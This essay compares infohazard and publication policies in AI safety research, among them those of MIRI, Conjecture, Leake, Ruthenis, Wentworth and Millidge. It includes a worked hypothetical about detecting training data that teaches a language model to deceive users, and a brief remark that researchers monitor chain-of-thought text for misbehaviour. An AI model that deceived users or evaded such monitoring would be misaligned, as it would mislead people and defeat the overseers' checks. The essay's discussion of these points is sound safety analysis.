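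Pace wrote in the LessWrong thread that most of the arguments seemed straightforward but this one had surprised him, and he asked whether it matched other people's experience. David Manheim answered that it did, and described a parallel in biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the things they fear, in case a malicious reader looks into them. He said that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss "imposes a real cost". MIRI's rule reduced the need for this separation in conversations between colleagues, but staff would still have to maintain it when talking to anyone outside.

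### What MIRI expected to gain by waiting, and what it would lose

Soares presented delay partly as a way of keeping options open, since MIRI could not take back a result once it was published. Waiting let MIRI decide later which findings to develop further, based partly on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. MIRI could also choose whether to share each finding with the general public, other closed safety groups, or only groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Soares expected MIRI to become better at making these decisions over time.

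The option to publish later loses value over time. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone else was to waste effort rediscovering it. For waiting to be worthwhile, MIRI would have to learn whether the result was safe before others rediscovered it and before it was too late to use. TurnTrout, a LessWrong user planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights into some new kind of optimisation. He still understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial.

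Soares then listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would lose some of the benefit of speeding up other researchers by sharing insights as they arose.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere.
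- It would struggle more to raise money, since prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
- It would pay the social and logistical costs of keeping secrets.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He said MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment, and he was not very worried about failing to speed up outsiders' work, for the reasons he had given about half-formed results. He thought MIRI would probably suffer the other three drawbacks in full.

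MIRI relied on meeting people in person to recruit them. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, and had hosted six interns and thirty summer fellows that year. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced five new research staff, with a sixth due in February, so the policy had not stopped hiring. Whether MIRI would have hired more or better people with its work in the open is unknown.

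Money helps to explain the timing. Soares said the policy's drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier, and that it was workable now because funding was less of a bottleneck and outreach no longer seemed to be MIRI's comparative advantage. In its appeal to donors that winter, MIRI (2018) reported that it had raised about $4.3 million between January and late November, against spending of around $3.5 million for the year, and that it had reserves for roughly a year and a half. Jack Clark (2018), in his weekly newsletter *Import AI*, attributed part of this financial security to the cryptocurrency boom of 2017, when people who had profited from the rise of Ethereum gave MIRI millions of dollars. With less money, MIRI might have found the same arguments just as convincing but been unable to act on them. Donors' response to funding work they could not read became a separate dispute.

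Readers pointed out drawbacks that were missing from the list. Hobson was mainly concerned about people who were not researchers yet. If AGI was still far off, many of those who would make the breakthroughs had not entered the field, and a bright student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its existing work. Soares had considered how MIRI would find and assess such people but not how they would learn. Pace called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field, though he thought it made sense for an organisation that had decided to do nothing but research for a few years. John Maxwell, another commenter, said that NASA has had three teams write the same software independently because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake, and suggested that AI safety could also benefit from several independent teams. Secrecy may well make a group more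 independent, but Maxwell also hoped that people could merge the best parts of different approaches, which they can do only if those approaches are shared.

### Exceptions, and how MIRI meant the rule to work

Hubinger joined MIRI about a year after the announcement, following an internship at OpenAI with Paul Christiano. He wrote on LessWrong that his research would remain public by default, and that he and MIRI had agreed his agenda was a reasonable exception. He strongly believed in collaborating with safety researchers and the wider machine learning community, which he thought required sharing results. He would still review his work for possible harm and try to publish anything that did not seem to pose a meaningful risk.

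Hubinger's subject may have made the exception easier. He worked on inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goals its developers trained it for, and applied it to amplification, Christiano's proposal for building up a capable AI from a person helped by weaker AI systems. Christiano took seriously the possibility that AGI would come from methods much like the current ones. A year earlier, a LessWrong user, rk, had suggested that somebody torn between MIRI's view and Christiano's could support both by being cautious with fundamental insights into intelligence while sharing work on aligning familiar kinds of system, if that work had little other use. MIRI's arrangement with Hubinger fit this division, though neither he nor MIRI gave it as the reason.

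In a comment under Hubinger's announcement, Soares explained nondisclosure-by-default in gentler terms than the 2018 post. MIRI's newsletter identified the comment as his. He wrote that if all the researchers in a programme think it should obviously be public, it should be, without "a bunch of bureaucracy". He predicted that the policy would greatly help researchers who felt partly uneasy about publishing. It was meant to free them from pressure to decide too early, not to override their considered conclusions. But because machine learning rewards people for publishing, he expected many in the field to decide that their work was obviously safe when the evidence did not warrant it.

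Under the 2018 version of the policy, a result usually stayed private unless somebody could point to a specific benefit from releasing it. Under the 2019 version, researchers could publish without showing such a benefit if they all agreed. Any one of them could still hold the work back by having doubts, so the decision lay mostly with the people doing the research. This policy is much less severe than its name suggests. But Soares was explaining it in a favorable context, an exception that everyone had already accepted, and his comment is not a record of how MIRI treated its core projects.

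A member of the LessWrong team, replying to Hubinger, described a drawback that remains even under a lenient policy. The writer had recently advised a friend not to "accept secrets lightly", because someone who holds even one wrong secret has to watch every conversation to avoid revealing it and cannot explain the true reasons for their beliefs. The writer thought such secrets made taking part in public discussion more trouble than it was worth for almost everyone involved, but did not conclude that nobody should work at MIRI. Soares had mentioned "social costs" in 2018 without specifying them, and this is plausibly the largest of them.

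### The reaction in the press

The policy got some attention outside the community. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all of its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. Researchers in the field, by contrast, routinely put papers online for free before any review. The headline overstated the change, since MIRI still published some of its work.

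Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, was sympathetic, telling Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences. In his newsletter, under the heading "Secrecy is not so crazy", he wrote that many AI researchers were privately considering when to withhold work, some because others could easily repurpose it and some because they feared powerful and unsafe systems later on. He pointed to OpenAI's April 2018 charter, in which the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In a later issue he reported that MIRI's decision had "inspired some strong feelings" among advocates of open publication.

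## Stricter and looser rules proposed by others

MIRI wrote its rule for its own staff, but anyone in AI safety with a promising idea had to decide whether to publish it. Other people proposed rules that ranged from publishing nothing about AI to publishing almost everything. Some of these rules were for one company and others were for the whole field.

### Publishing nothing

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, asked people to stop publishing ideas, insights and research about AI altogether. She wanted trusted alignment researchers to share such work only in private, and LessWrong users to focus on teaching one another to reason well. People who learned to reason well might eventually work out how to build a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than humans, but she expected them to realise first that building one was a bad idea.

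Leake argued that people who have an insight about AI usually can't tell whether it will help somebody build an aligned superintelligence or just any superintelligence. She thought the aligned kind was much harder to build, and that far more people, with far more money, were working on the other kind, so an idea of uncertain use was more likely to help them. On this view, a paper has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities, because the outcome depends on which effort succeeds first.

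She gave two reasons to expect few papers to pass this test. First, alignment is fragile, so someone who copies an aligned design with a few changes or mistakes will probably build an unaligned system. Second, if good reasoners are more likely to choose alignment, alignment researchers are also more likely to have already worked out the ideas they need, so a new publication mostly helps everyone else.

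Leake did not exempt discussion of ideas that were already public, because how public an idea is is a matter of degree. If a ship has "85% sailed", she argued, nobody should push it to 87%. (This applies Bostrom's attention hazard to almost everything.) She did not exempt minor work either, because she thought a small step in the wrong direction was still in the wrong direction. She also thought it did not help to label an idea as scary, since readers would learn from the label that the idea is powerful.

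Leake admitted that researchers had nowhere to share ideas privately. She proposed that they keep their ideas to themselves or, if that was too hard, stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022) had already identified no system for private sharing, only informal networks of people who passed documents around, and suggested that these would be hard to expand safely. Researchers outside such networks who followed Leake's request would therefore have no one to share their ideas with.

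Leake's argument depends mostly on the imbalance in numbers. Uncertainty alone gives no reason to expect harm, since an idea with unknown effects could just as well do good. Leake named interpretability as work that OpenAI would use to move faster, but she did not trace any alignment paper to a stronger system. She also judged ideas by whether they help or harm and largely ignored how much, which makes it hard to see how a large benefit to a few safety researchers could ever outweigh small benefits to many others.

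The obvious objection to not publishing is that nobody would then solve alignment. Leake granted that silence would make the work harder, but she preferred it to the status quo because alignment needs more sequential work, and so more time. But sequential work also suffers badly when researchers cannot see one another's results, because someone who could find the fourth step may never learn that another researcher has found the third.

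### Other people's secrets

In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for ideas that researchers hear from others. If a researcher tells a colleague about an idea and worries that it is dangerous, the colleague should not write a public post calling it wrong, trivial or irrelevant, even if the colleague believes it is.

The reason is that alignment researchers have very different models of how AI could go wrong. One of these models is probably close to the truth, but nobody knows which, and nearly everyone except its proponent finds it unconvincing. If researchers all feel free to repeat whatever seems harmless under their own model, they will leak dangerous ideas too. Or people will stop confiding in anyone outside their own circle, and will hear only ideas from within it.

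Taken literally, this would let anybody ban any topic. Ruthenis gave the example of a stranger in the street who insists that nobody must ever mention birds. The rule therefore lets people discuss an idea if they already knew it, or if their own research later leads them to it. Telling someone who follows the rule about a hazard does not make them more likely to spread it. Ruthenis considered such people only "mostly" safe to confide in, because they might use the idea in their own work, or drift towards it half-consciously and then believe they had found it independently.

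One commenter asked whether Bob's worries about Alice's research would stop a third person from discussing it, and called that a terrible policy because some people think everything is exfohazardous. Ruthenis had meant a narrower rule in which only the person who shares an idea can restrict it, so Leake's general disapproval of publishing would not bind anybody. The commenter then offered a cleaner version, in which someone who hears something from a person who considers it dangerous must not tell anyone until the date they would have known it anyway.

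Another commenter said this was simply how to treat any secret. Someone replied that people keep a friend's personal secret because the friend would mind, whereas whether information endangers the world looks like a question of fact. A listener who doubts the danger may feel entitled to share the information.

The cleaner version is difficult to apply because it depends on when the listener would have found the idea alone, which nobody can observe. The listener has to estimate this, often while wanting to talk, and ideas tend to seem more obvious after one hears them. The rule also binds people who never promised secrecy. The critic was happy to honour an explicit request for secrecy, and a researcher who asks for a promise before sharing an idea avoids most of the difficulty.

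### Conjecture's procedure

Conjecture tried to turn such principles into company procedure. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, an open community that builds and releases language models, and he said infohazards had been hard to handle there. Before Conjecture's policy came out, he explained that he wanted sharing to be deliberate, because nobody can take information back once it has spread, but that he did not want to make publication as difficult as possible.

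Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered employees, interns and collaborators. It applied only to information that could directly advance AGI capabilities, and the company specifically excluded information that would merely damage its reputation. Conjecture listed five things that staff should presume it would be dangerous to leak:

- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique that trains networks faster
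- a new theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The techniques in the last two examples are public, but Conjecture included them because other developers might learn from its interest which of the many published techniques were worth trying.

Conjecture's policy assigns every project one of three levels: secret, private or public. Staff may share secret information only with named individuals, and private information only with particular groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and another safety organisation. They may share public information with anyone, though they should use some discretion. Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects and code repositories because people find it easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. It accepted that some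 harmless material would become secret as a result.

Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which details they may mention more widely. For a secret project, everyone on the list has to agree to those exceptions. An "infohazard coordinator" has access to everything. Leahy held this role, with three colleagues in line to succeed him. Other employees may say only that they work on something secret, and ideally don't know how many secret projects exist.

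To bring somebody new into a secret, a member first consults the project leader and then gives the rest of the team a chance to object. The coordinator settles any disagreement. He can also veto a unanimous choice, though he is supposed to do this only if he knows something about the person that the team does not.

These internal restrictions differ greatly from MIRI's policy. Both organizations let people discuss an idea before judging its danger, but Conjecture limited which colleagues they could discuss it with until then.

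Starting a secret project is easy. Anyone can ask for one, the default answer is yes, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Conjecture wanted any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities to begin this way. Releasing the work takes more effort:

1. To move a project from secret to private, every member and the coordinator must agree.
2. To move it from private to public, every member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve.

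Conjecture suggested Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and John Wentworth as possible outsiders, but it was still approaching people when it published the policy. It advised against moving public work back to private but allowed moving especially sensitive material from public to secret, while warning that the attempt could attract attention.

Deliberate leaks lead to immediate dismissal, even for executives. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see how he reached the decision. If he is the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour decides instead, possibly with help from outside reviewers. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, particularly in the first months, so that staff would report them quickly.

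Conjecture also advised its staff to share secrets by talking where possible, since written notes leave traces, and to remember that Google Docs keeps deleted text in a document's history. Staff should not tell secrets to romantic partners, because every employee would then have to trust every other employee's partner. If somebody at a meeting describes an idea close to a secret project, an employee may listen and ask how far the person has got, but may not discuss the project in return, even if the two might never meet again.

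Some of Conjecture's advice to staff is hard to reconcile. It told them to be open, when asked directly, about following a policy of hiding information, but also said it was usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards existed.

Many of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues and talked to them mostly about work. The company said it expected secret projects to leave some of them stressed or isolated, and it thought people in that state were more likely to leak. It considered giving everyone at least one project they could discuss, or letting a trusted friend know only the outline of the secret, but it guaranteed neither. By default, it preferred not to employ people who had difficulty keeping secrets.

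### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture justified the internal walls with a short calculation. Suppose a company has 30 people, and each of them keeps all its secrets with probability *p*. If one person's success or failure tells us nothing about anyone else's, the probability that all 30 succeed is *p* multiplied by itself 30 times:

- 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74
- 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21
- 0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.04

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. This is a fair conclusion if each of the 30 people is 90% or 95% reliable, but if each is 99% reliable, most likely nobody leaks anything. A 95% chance of no leak would require each person to be about 99.8% reliable.

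The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which Conjecture did not mention and which is unlikely to be exactly true. Colleagues share habits and pressures, and someone who hears a co-worker talk loosely may become less careful. Leaks would then tend to cluster, making the chance of no leak higher than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either everybody keeps quiet or everybody talks, 95% reliability gives a 95% chance of no leak instead of 21%. The general point still holds, because telling another person never makes a secret safer.

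Smaller groups help because fewer people have to keep each secret. If each person is 95% reliable, five people keep a secret with a probability of 77%. But if all 30 employees still have some secret to keep, the chance that nobody in the company leaks anything is still 21%. Limiting each secret to a small group mainly reduces how much gets out when somebody talks.

A reader pointed out that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it becomes to downgrade it, because each of them has to agree. If ten people each had a 95% chance of approving a sensible release, independently, all ten would approve it only about 60% of the time. Any one of them can block it by being slow or unusually cautious. The reader wanted a rule that would not make decisions so much harder for large groups.

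### How people received the policy

A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, found Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* thoughtful but worried that it would slow research down. The commenter preferred to give each decision to one person rather than decide by consensus, perhaps with a veto for some number of others. The commenter also said that outside reviewers tend to take months over something that should take days, so they should agree to a deadline, such as a month. In the commenter's view, the coordinator should answer questions about sharing private work on the same day, and requests to add somebody to a secret within two days. Otherwise a team might find out much later that a useful colleague could have been helping.

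The same commenter thought Leahy would find it hard to plan because, if he alone knew every secret, he could not discuss the company's whole strategy with anybody. The commenter suggested giving a second person full access.

Other readers wanted to know what counts as dangerous. The LessWrong user who asked that November for the best current infohazard policy was told about Conjecture's. They replied that it was more of a process document and that, apart from the five examples, it seemed to leave the judgement to project leaders and the coordinator. This is accurate, and a serious limitation. Conjecture set out in detail who may hear about a result and who must sign off on it, but gave the people signing off little help in deciding whether to do so, so two companies could follow the procedure exactly and reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

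In June 2023, two anonymous critics published a long attack on Conjecture on the EA Forum, partly about this concentration of judgement. They said the policy divided up research in a fairly standard way, similar to practice at hedge funds and in classified projects, but was also one of the most restrictive at any AI company. They argued that because only Leahy could see everything, employees might be unable to evaluate the company's strategy or tell whether its work was adding to the danger. They also doubted that the policy would last, because either Leahy, as chief executive, or a majority of the owners could overturn it, and Leahy had changed his mind before about releasing language models. EleutherAI had released one of the largest public models five months before the policy appeared.

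Conjecture called the article a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. Its reply accused the critics of using outdated information and private conversations and offered to debate its strategy in public, but did not address what they said about the infohazard policy. The critics were hostile, and some readers found them overconfident, but their point about Leahy's access does not depend on any private source. Anyone can check it against the policy's text.

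Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules so they could all speak more freely with one another. It later said that many people had expressed support but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. Some may have had private rules, but these would help cooperation less because outsiders could not know what they were.

There is little evidence about how Conjecture's policy worked in practice, and outsiders cannot tell whether it prevented a leak or led to anyone losing a job. In mid-2023, the critics said Conjecture was still citing it to withhold details of its new research plan, an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps. Conjecture had promised to review the policy every quarter. One reader asked for a report after six months, while noting that the report might itself leak something. Conjecture does not seem to have published any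 report on those reviews, and its online copy of the policy, still dated July 2022, has no note on whether it remains in force.

### Relying on obscurity

John Wentworth, one of the outsiders Conjecture hoped to consult, published looser principles in 2022. He thought theoretical researchers could usually write in public because of what he called the "Nobody Cares" model. Under this model, the typical paper gets almost no citations, and the people who build AI systems have good reason to ignore most theory, since most clever-sounding ideas don't work and the rest need months of further effort. Builders start to pay attention when somebody produces an impressive demonstration or the author is already well known.

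Obscurity therefore protects most alignment theory, as long as its author avoids impressive demonstrations, has little reputation outside the field, and is not working on anything that would immediately make AI more powerful. If the author later becomes famous, people will go back and read the old posts, so anyone who relies on obscurity has to be willing to stay obscure or keep later successes quiet.

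Wentworth would not publish results that could directly improve AI systems, and might tell nobody about them, since even a handful of readers could try one out and produce a demonstration. He expected most secrecy to last only until somebody had tested the idea on a limited problem. He reserved strict security for results that an adversary such as a spy agency was likely to notice and could quickly turn into a very large gain. He thought ordinary theorists did not need to worry much about spies, who rarely publish what they steal.

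Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Wentworth had the wrong readers in mind. Byrnes worried about the few pioneers who look for neglected ideas long before others see the point of them, rather than the many engineers who follow fashion. He compared such a pioneer to someone trying to build the first rocket, who ignores newspaper stories about faster trains and searches the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles. Wentworth replied that he was "basically convinced" he should think about this case, since a pioneer looking for work on abstraction, Wentworth's own subject, could easily find his.

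Another commenter argued that the approach was self-defeating because whoever builds AGI will not use alignment research that nobody cares about. The commenter added that the field needs money and talented people, many of whom want recognition. They accepted some risk of advancing capabilities in return, partly because they believed that AGI built on theoretical insight would be safer than AGI built by trial and error, even if it came sooner. Wentworth answered that people who understand the alignment problem know what to look for and can find obscure work. But Byrnes's pioneers also know what to look for, so this reply helps Wentworth with the commenter's objection but strengthens Byrnes's.

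Another worry was that a researcher could publish 95% of a dangerous discovery in harmless-looking pieces and see the danger only after finding the last piece. By then, somebody else could supply the missing 5%. Wentworth guessed from intuition that publishing 95% of the insights would shorten the average time until an outsider used them by about 10%, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would shorten it by about 20%. He compared the published insights to a nearly complete software library that nobody has heard of, so other programmers start from scratch. He conceded that his work was most likely to help capabilities in exactly the cases where it was useful for alignment.

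One reader offered a simple model that would permit even more publication. Suppose AGI arrives when the world has produced *C* units of capabilities research, and is safe only if the world has also produced enough alignment research by then. Other people produce *r* units of alignment for every unit of capabilities, so without any given paper there will be *rC* units of alignment when AGI arrives. A paper that adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities brings that moment forward, because others now need to produce only *C − c* units of capabilities. The total amount of alignment research at that point is

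*r(C − c) + a = rC + (a − rc)*

The paper improves the odds whenever *a/c* is greater than *r*. If safety makes up 2% of all AI research, *r* is about 1/49, and a paper that helps capabilities ten times as much as alignment meets this condition. Leake used the same imbalance to argue against publishing. She required a paper to help alignment more than capabilities, and expected *c* to be large for almost any paper because so many readers want to build stronger systems.

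The model is weak because it treats research as interchangeable units that add up, an assumption its author admitted was dubious. One missing insight may matter more than a hundred ordinary papers. Wentworth did not accept the rule on its own, because a better ratio doesn't help if the total still falls short. Someone who thinks alignment will fail unless something unexpected prevents it should mostly want delay, and would hold back nearly everything.

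### Dropping harmful lines of work

A researcher can also avoid having dangerous results to hide. A person funded by MIRI described this practice in a comment under a review of AI safety organisations. The commenter was probably Vanessa Kosoy, who elsewhere describes herself in similar terms, as a research associate who receives money from MIRI but is not an employee and does not know its secrets. The comment also ends by calling for more public discussion of how to decide what to publish, as Kosoy did in a September 2020 post.

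MIRI's nondisclosure policy had no direct effect on the writer, who published the vast majority of their work, limited only by the time it took to write up. The writer did not pursue lines of research that seemed likely to increase risk. The work that stayed private was mostly early ideas that the writer never developed.

This practice avoids much of the procedure that Conjecture needed. There are few secrets to leak, and colleagues can read and criticise nearly everything the researcher finishes. But the researcher has to judge an idea when they know least about it, and Soares distrusted such early judgements. The practice can also permanently lose an alignment result that somebody needed, because a line of work that looks harmful at first may turn out to contain one.

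### One result under six rules

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a way to detect which training examples teach a language model to deceive its users. While testing it on a small model, she notices that it also detects examples that teach the model nothing. Skipping those might cut the cost of training by a fifth, but she hasn't tried it on a large model.

| Rule | What happens to the result | Who decides |
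|---|---|---|
| Leake | She publishes nothing and tells at most a few trusted alignment researchers | The researcher |
| Ruthenis | A colleague who hears of it from her keeps quiet, even if he thinks the saving is an illusion, unless he finds it himself | The colleague, on her model of the risk |
| Conjecture | It becomes a secret project, and a public release needs the consent of its members and most of the outside reviewers | The team, the coordinator and outsiders |
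| MIRI in 2018 | It stays internal unless somebody identifies a specific safety benefit from releasing it | MIRI |
| Wentworth | She withholds the saving while she tests it, and publishes if it turns out not to matter | The researcher |
| Dropping harmful work | She stops if she expects more harm than good, and otherwise publishes | The researcher |

She might try to publish the detector and leave out the saving. Leake would object that an engineer who studied the detector could notice the saving too. Conjecture's staff would probably have to keep both parts secret at first, since the company classified whole projects. She would have a reasonable case for release under MIRI's rule, because other developers could use the detector to find deception. Wentworth's principles create a different problem, because developers will probably ignore the detector until they see it work on a real model,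 but an impressive demonstration would draw their attention to the rest of her research.

Suppose she then finds the same saving proposed in an old paper that few people read. Wentworth would probably let her discuss it, since one more mention is unlikely to spread an idea that has long been public without catching on. Leake would still want her to keep quiet, and so would Conjecture if it planned to use the technique.

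If the saving disappears in a larger test, Wentworth's reason for withholding it no longer applies, and Conjecture's team could apply to make the project public. Leake would still ask what else the detector might help people build. If the test confirms the saving, a researcher who drops harmful work can stop at once, but she already knows how to make training cheaper and still has to decide whom to tell.

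## The objection that the label is overused and blocks correction

All of these rules require somebody to judge whether an idea is dangerous. In August 2023 Beren Millidge argued on his blog that people in AI safety often got this judgement wrong, and that secrecy kept them from finding out. He had worked under Conjecture's secrecy policy for about eight months, as the company's head of research from September 2022 to May 2023. He then co-founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and left it in July to start Zyphra, which develops AI models.

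Millidge wrote that he had believed in keeping dangerous ideas secret when he entered the field, but changed his mind after watching how secrecy worked in practice. When he wrote this, he was building AI for a living, which gave him a motive to dislike rules against sharing capabilities ideas. But he had also heard secrets that outside critics had not. He still thought that somebody who discovered how to train networks a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet, but objected that people applied the label "infohazard" to much weaker ideas. He attributed this mainly to honest error, although he also thought the label could bring people status and serve those in power.

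### How a mistaken claim survives

Suppose a safety researcher thinks of a new way to order training data that might let models learn much faster, and she decides the idea is dangerous. On Millidge's account, she probably won't test it, because a proper experiment is slow and fiddly, many alignment researchers have neither the skills nor the desire to run one, and her colleagues may look down on her for doing capabilities work. She probably won't search the literature properly either, because that is tedious and seems to have little point once she has decided not to pursue the idea. She also won't describe it to outsiders, who might recognise it or see at once why it fails.

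Each of these choices makes sense if the idea is dangerous, but together they leave her no way to learn that it isn't. She keeps believing she has made a dangerous discovery, concludes that such discoveries are easy to make, and becomes quicker to see danger in her next idea. Nobody can catch her exaggerating, so Millidge expected such claims to multiply.

Millidge thought the lack of testing was especially harmful in machine learning, where clever ideas often fail in practice and some of the best ones sounded stupid at first. A researcher who never sees results cannot learn to tell a plausible idea from a good one. In an analogy he admitted was uncharitable, Millidge compared the situation to a party of socialist intellectuals who all claim to have ideas for billion-dollar companies but are too principled to exploit the workers by founding them. Some of them might be right, but a listener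 has little reason to think so.

Even a thorough literature search couldn't confirm that the researcher's idea is new, though it could show that the idea is old. Researchers can rarely publish failed attempts, so an apparent gap in the literature may be something that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

Millidge also saw people discourage one another from sharing published machine learning papers because the contents seemed hazardous. This makes the problem worse, since people who read less of the literature are less likely to recognise an old idea. Conjecture's policy could have had this effect, because the company told staff to presume that revealing its interest in certain published techniques was dangerous.

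A researcher on a secret project cannot discuss problems with most colleagues. Millidge thought a safety organisation should trust the people it had hired not to advance capabilities. Conjecture's case for restricting information internally rested on a calculation of how likely 30 people were to keep a secret. Millidge's argument doesn't fully answer this, because employees who would not misuse what they know can still leak it through carelessness.

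In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) promised to publish faster, even if some of the results were "stupid", so that outsiders could correct them, but they exempted infohazardous work. Their account of one public project shows what feedback the exempted work could miss. The company had spent months on a theory of how to think about models like GPT, and the resulting post was popular, but more experienced alignment researchers, who had already developed their own intuitions, didn't find the theory helpful. The company could hardly have learned this if only its own staff had seen the project.

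Ben Pace commented under the retrospective that his main advice to Conjecture had been to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them. Outside reviewers also had trouble evaluating the company's work. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous attack on Conjecture from June 2023, assessed its public research but cautioned that the infohazard policy might have hidden some of its work.

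### The ideas that turned out to be old

Millidge said he had many times heard people call an idea "super infohazardous", then later learned what it was and recognised it as something that had been in the literature for years. Other researchers had usually tried it with mixed results, which explained why few people used it and why the person who reinvented it had never heard of it.

He gave no count and named none of the ideas. His report is still good evidence that the mistake happened repeatedly among people he knew, because he had published widely in machine learning and was well placed to recognise old work. But it doesn't show how common the mistake was, because we don't know what share of the secrets he recognised. If it was fifteen out of twenty, the label meant very little in his circle, but not necessarily if it was five out of a hundred.

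The secrets he heard were also an unrepresentative sample. He could only judge ideas people were willing to tell him, and people probably guard the ideas they are surest about most closely. If he did hear a new and powerful idea, he had good reason to leave it out of a blog post. Both effects would make the ideas in his essay look weaker than the ones people were hiding. An old idea with mixed results can also be harmful, since it may start to work with more data and computing power, as neural networks did after decades on the margins of AI.

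But if Millidge was right that most of the hidden ideas were old or useless, the world would lose little by not hearing about them, as a LessWrong commenter noted in defence of withholding doubtful ideas. The harm would come from the resulting false beliefs. Safety researchers who think they and their friends regularly stumble on breakthroughs have reason to expect AI to advance faster than it will, and to spend time guarding secrets that protect nobody. They may also hide ideas that alignment researchers could have used.

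### Four tests for a justified claim

Millidge proposed that people should call an idea infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence that it meets all of these conditions:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- The machine learning community does not already know about it.
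- It has no value for safety.

His wording of the last condition is muddled. He asks for no reason to expect a *difference* between an idea's effects on safety and on capabilities, then says this means the idea is purely about capabilities. But an idea that helps only capabilities does affect the two differently, so he presumably meant the second version.

The case that best illustrates the tests began as a rumour. In December 2023 a LessWrong user called Noosphere89 posted a link to Millidge's essay, and a reader asked for examples of supposedly dangerous ideas that had turned out to be old. Somebody replied that, as they understood it, people at Conjecture had come up with chain-of-thought prompting and classed it as infohazardous shortly before papers describing it appeared. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which can make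 it much better at problems such as multi-step arithmetic.

The commenter had no inside knowledge, and the dates don't fit the story well. Researchers at Google published the best-known paper on the technique in January 2022, and Leahy and colleagues date Conjecture's founding to March. The founders may have had the idea earlier, the story may be about a later variant, or it may be wrong.

The tests can still be applied to someone who thought of the technique in 2021. It passes the test of a substantial gain, at least in hindsight. Showing that it worked at scale would have required access to a large model, because small models benefited little or not at all. A researcher who had tried it only on a small model might have wrongly dismissed it. It would probably have counted as new to most of the field then, although the commenter thought any schoolteacher would find it obvious.

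But chain-of-thought prompting fails Millidge's requirement that an infohazard have no value for safety, because the model writes out its steps and safety researchers now monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. By that standard, nobody should have called the technique infohazardous, even though it became a foundation of the later "reasoning" models, which were a major advance in capabilities. Secrecy would probably have achieved little in this case, because other researchers were so close behind. That is a better reason to reject the label than the one Millidge's tests provide, since they let even a small safety benefit outweigh any gain in capabilities.

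### What the critics of the tests got right

Requiring proof at scale creates a practical problem, because a researcher usually cannot get it without doing the capabilities work she was trying to avoid or asking somebody else to do it. By then, more people know the idea and there is a convincing demonstration that could leak. Wentworth's rule handles this better, since he would keep a promising result private while testing it on a limited problem. The test gives the researcher the feedback that Millidge wanted, and she can publish if the idea fails.

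A LessWrong commenter also objected that some dangerous ideas would for a long time fail a test at scale. Like Byrnes in his reply to Wentworth, the commenter compared a future AI system to the first rocket. Inventing a component of the rocket's fuel is real progress, but it doesn't make any existing aeroplane faster. The commenter thought the most hazardous AI work might be going on in theoretical neuroscience, where researchers build unimpressive models that each explain a small part of how the brain works.

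This objection shows that proof at scale can't be required in every case. It also shows why the requirement is tempting, because anybody can say that an idea with no present use is a component of some future rocket. Soares's comparison with probability theory has the same weakness. A person who makes such a claim could still explain what is missing, what the idea would do with the missing piece in place, and what finding would show that the worry was mistaken. Millidge's demand for evidence is reasonable if it is limited to that kind of explanation.

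The same commenter thought Millidge should have asked who would tell an idea to whom, and how, rather than whether the idea is infohazardous at all. Somebody has probably already proposed the next great change in AI, and the proposal's obscurity offers protection, much as Wentworth described. A stranger who repeats the proposal does little harm, but a famous researcher who endorses it in a conference speech might do much more. The test of prior knowledge therefore doesn't account for how an idea already in the literature can become more dangerous when an influential person takes it up.

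Instead of the rule about safety value, the commenter suggested asking whether capabilities researchers would soon find and publish the idea anyway. If so, a safety researcher could work on something else until they published it, even if the idea had some use for alignment. Another commenter asked whether hiding the idea would slow capabilities by more months than the secrecy procedures would slow alignment.

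Suppose, as a rough example, that an untested idea has a 5% chance of working and that other people would publish it in six months. Keeping it secret delays a working technique by an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days. It delays powerful AI by less than that, since one technique is only part of the work. If secrecy procedures took up two weeks of a safety team's time, the loss would probably outweigh the benefit. But if the idea had a 50% chance of working and nobody else was likely to find it for five years, the average delay would be 2.5 years, and two weeks would be a small loss in comparison.

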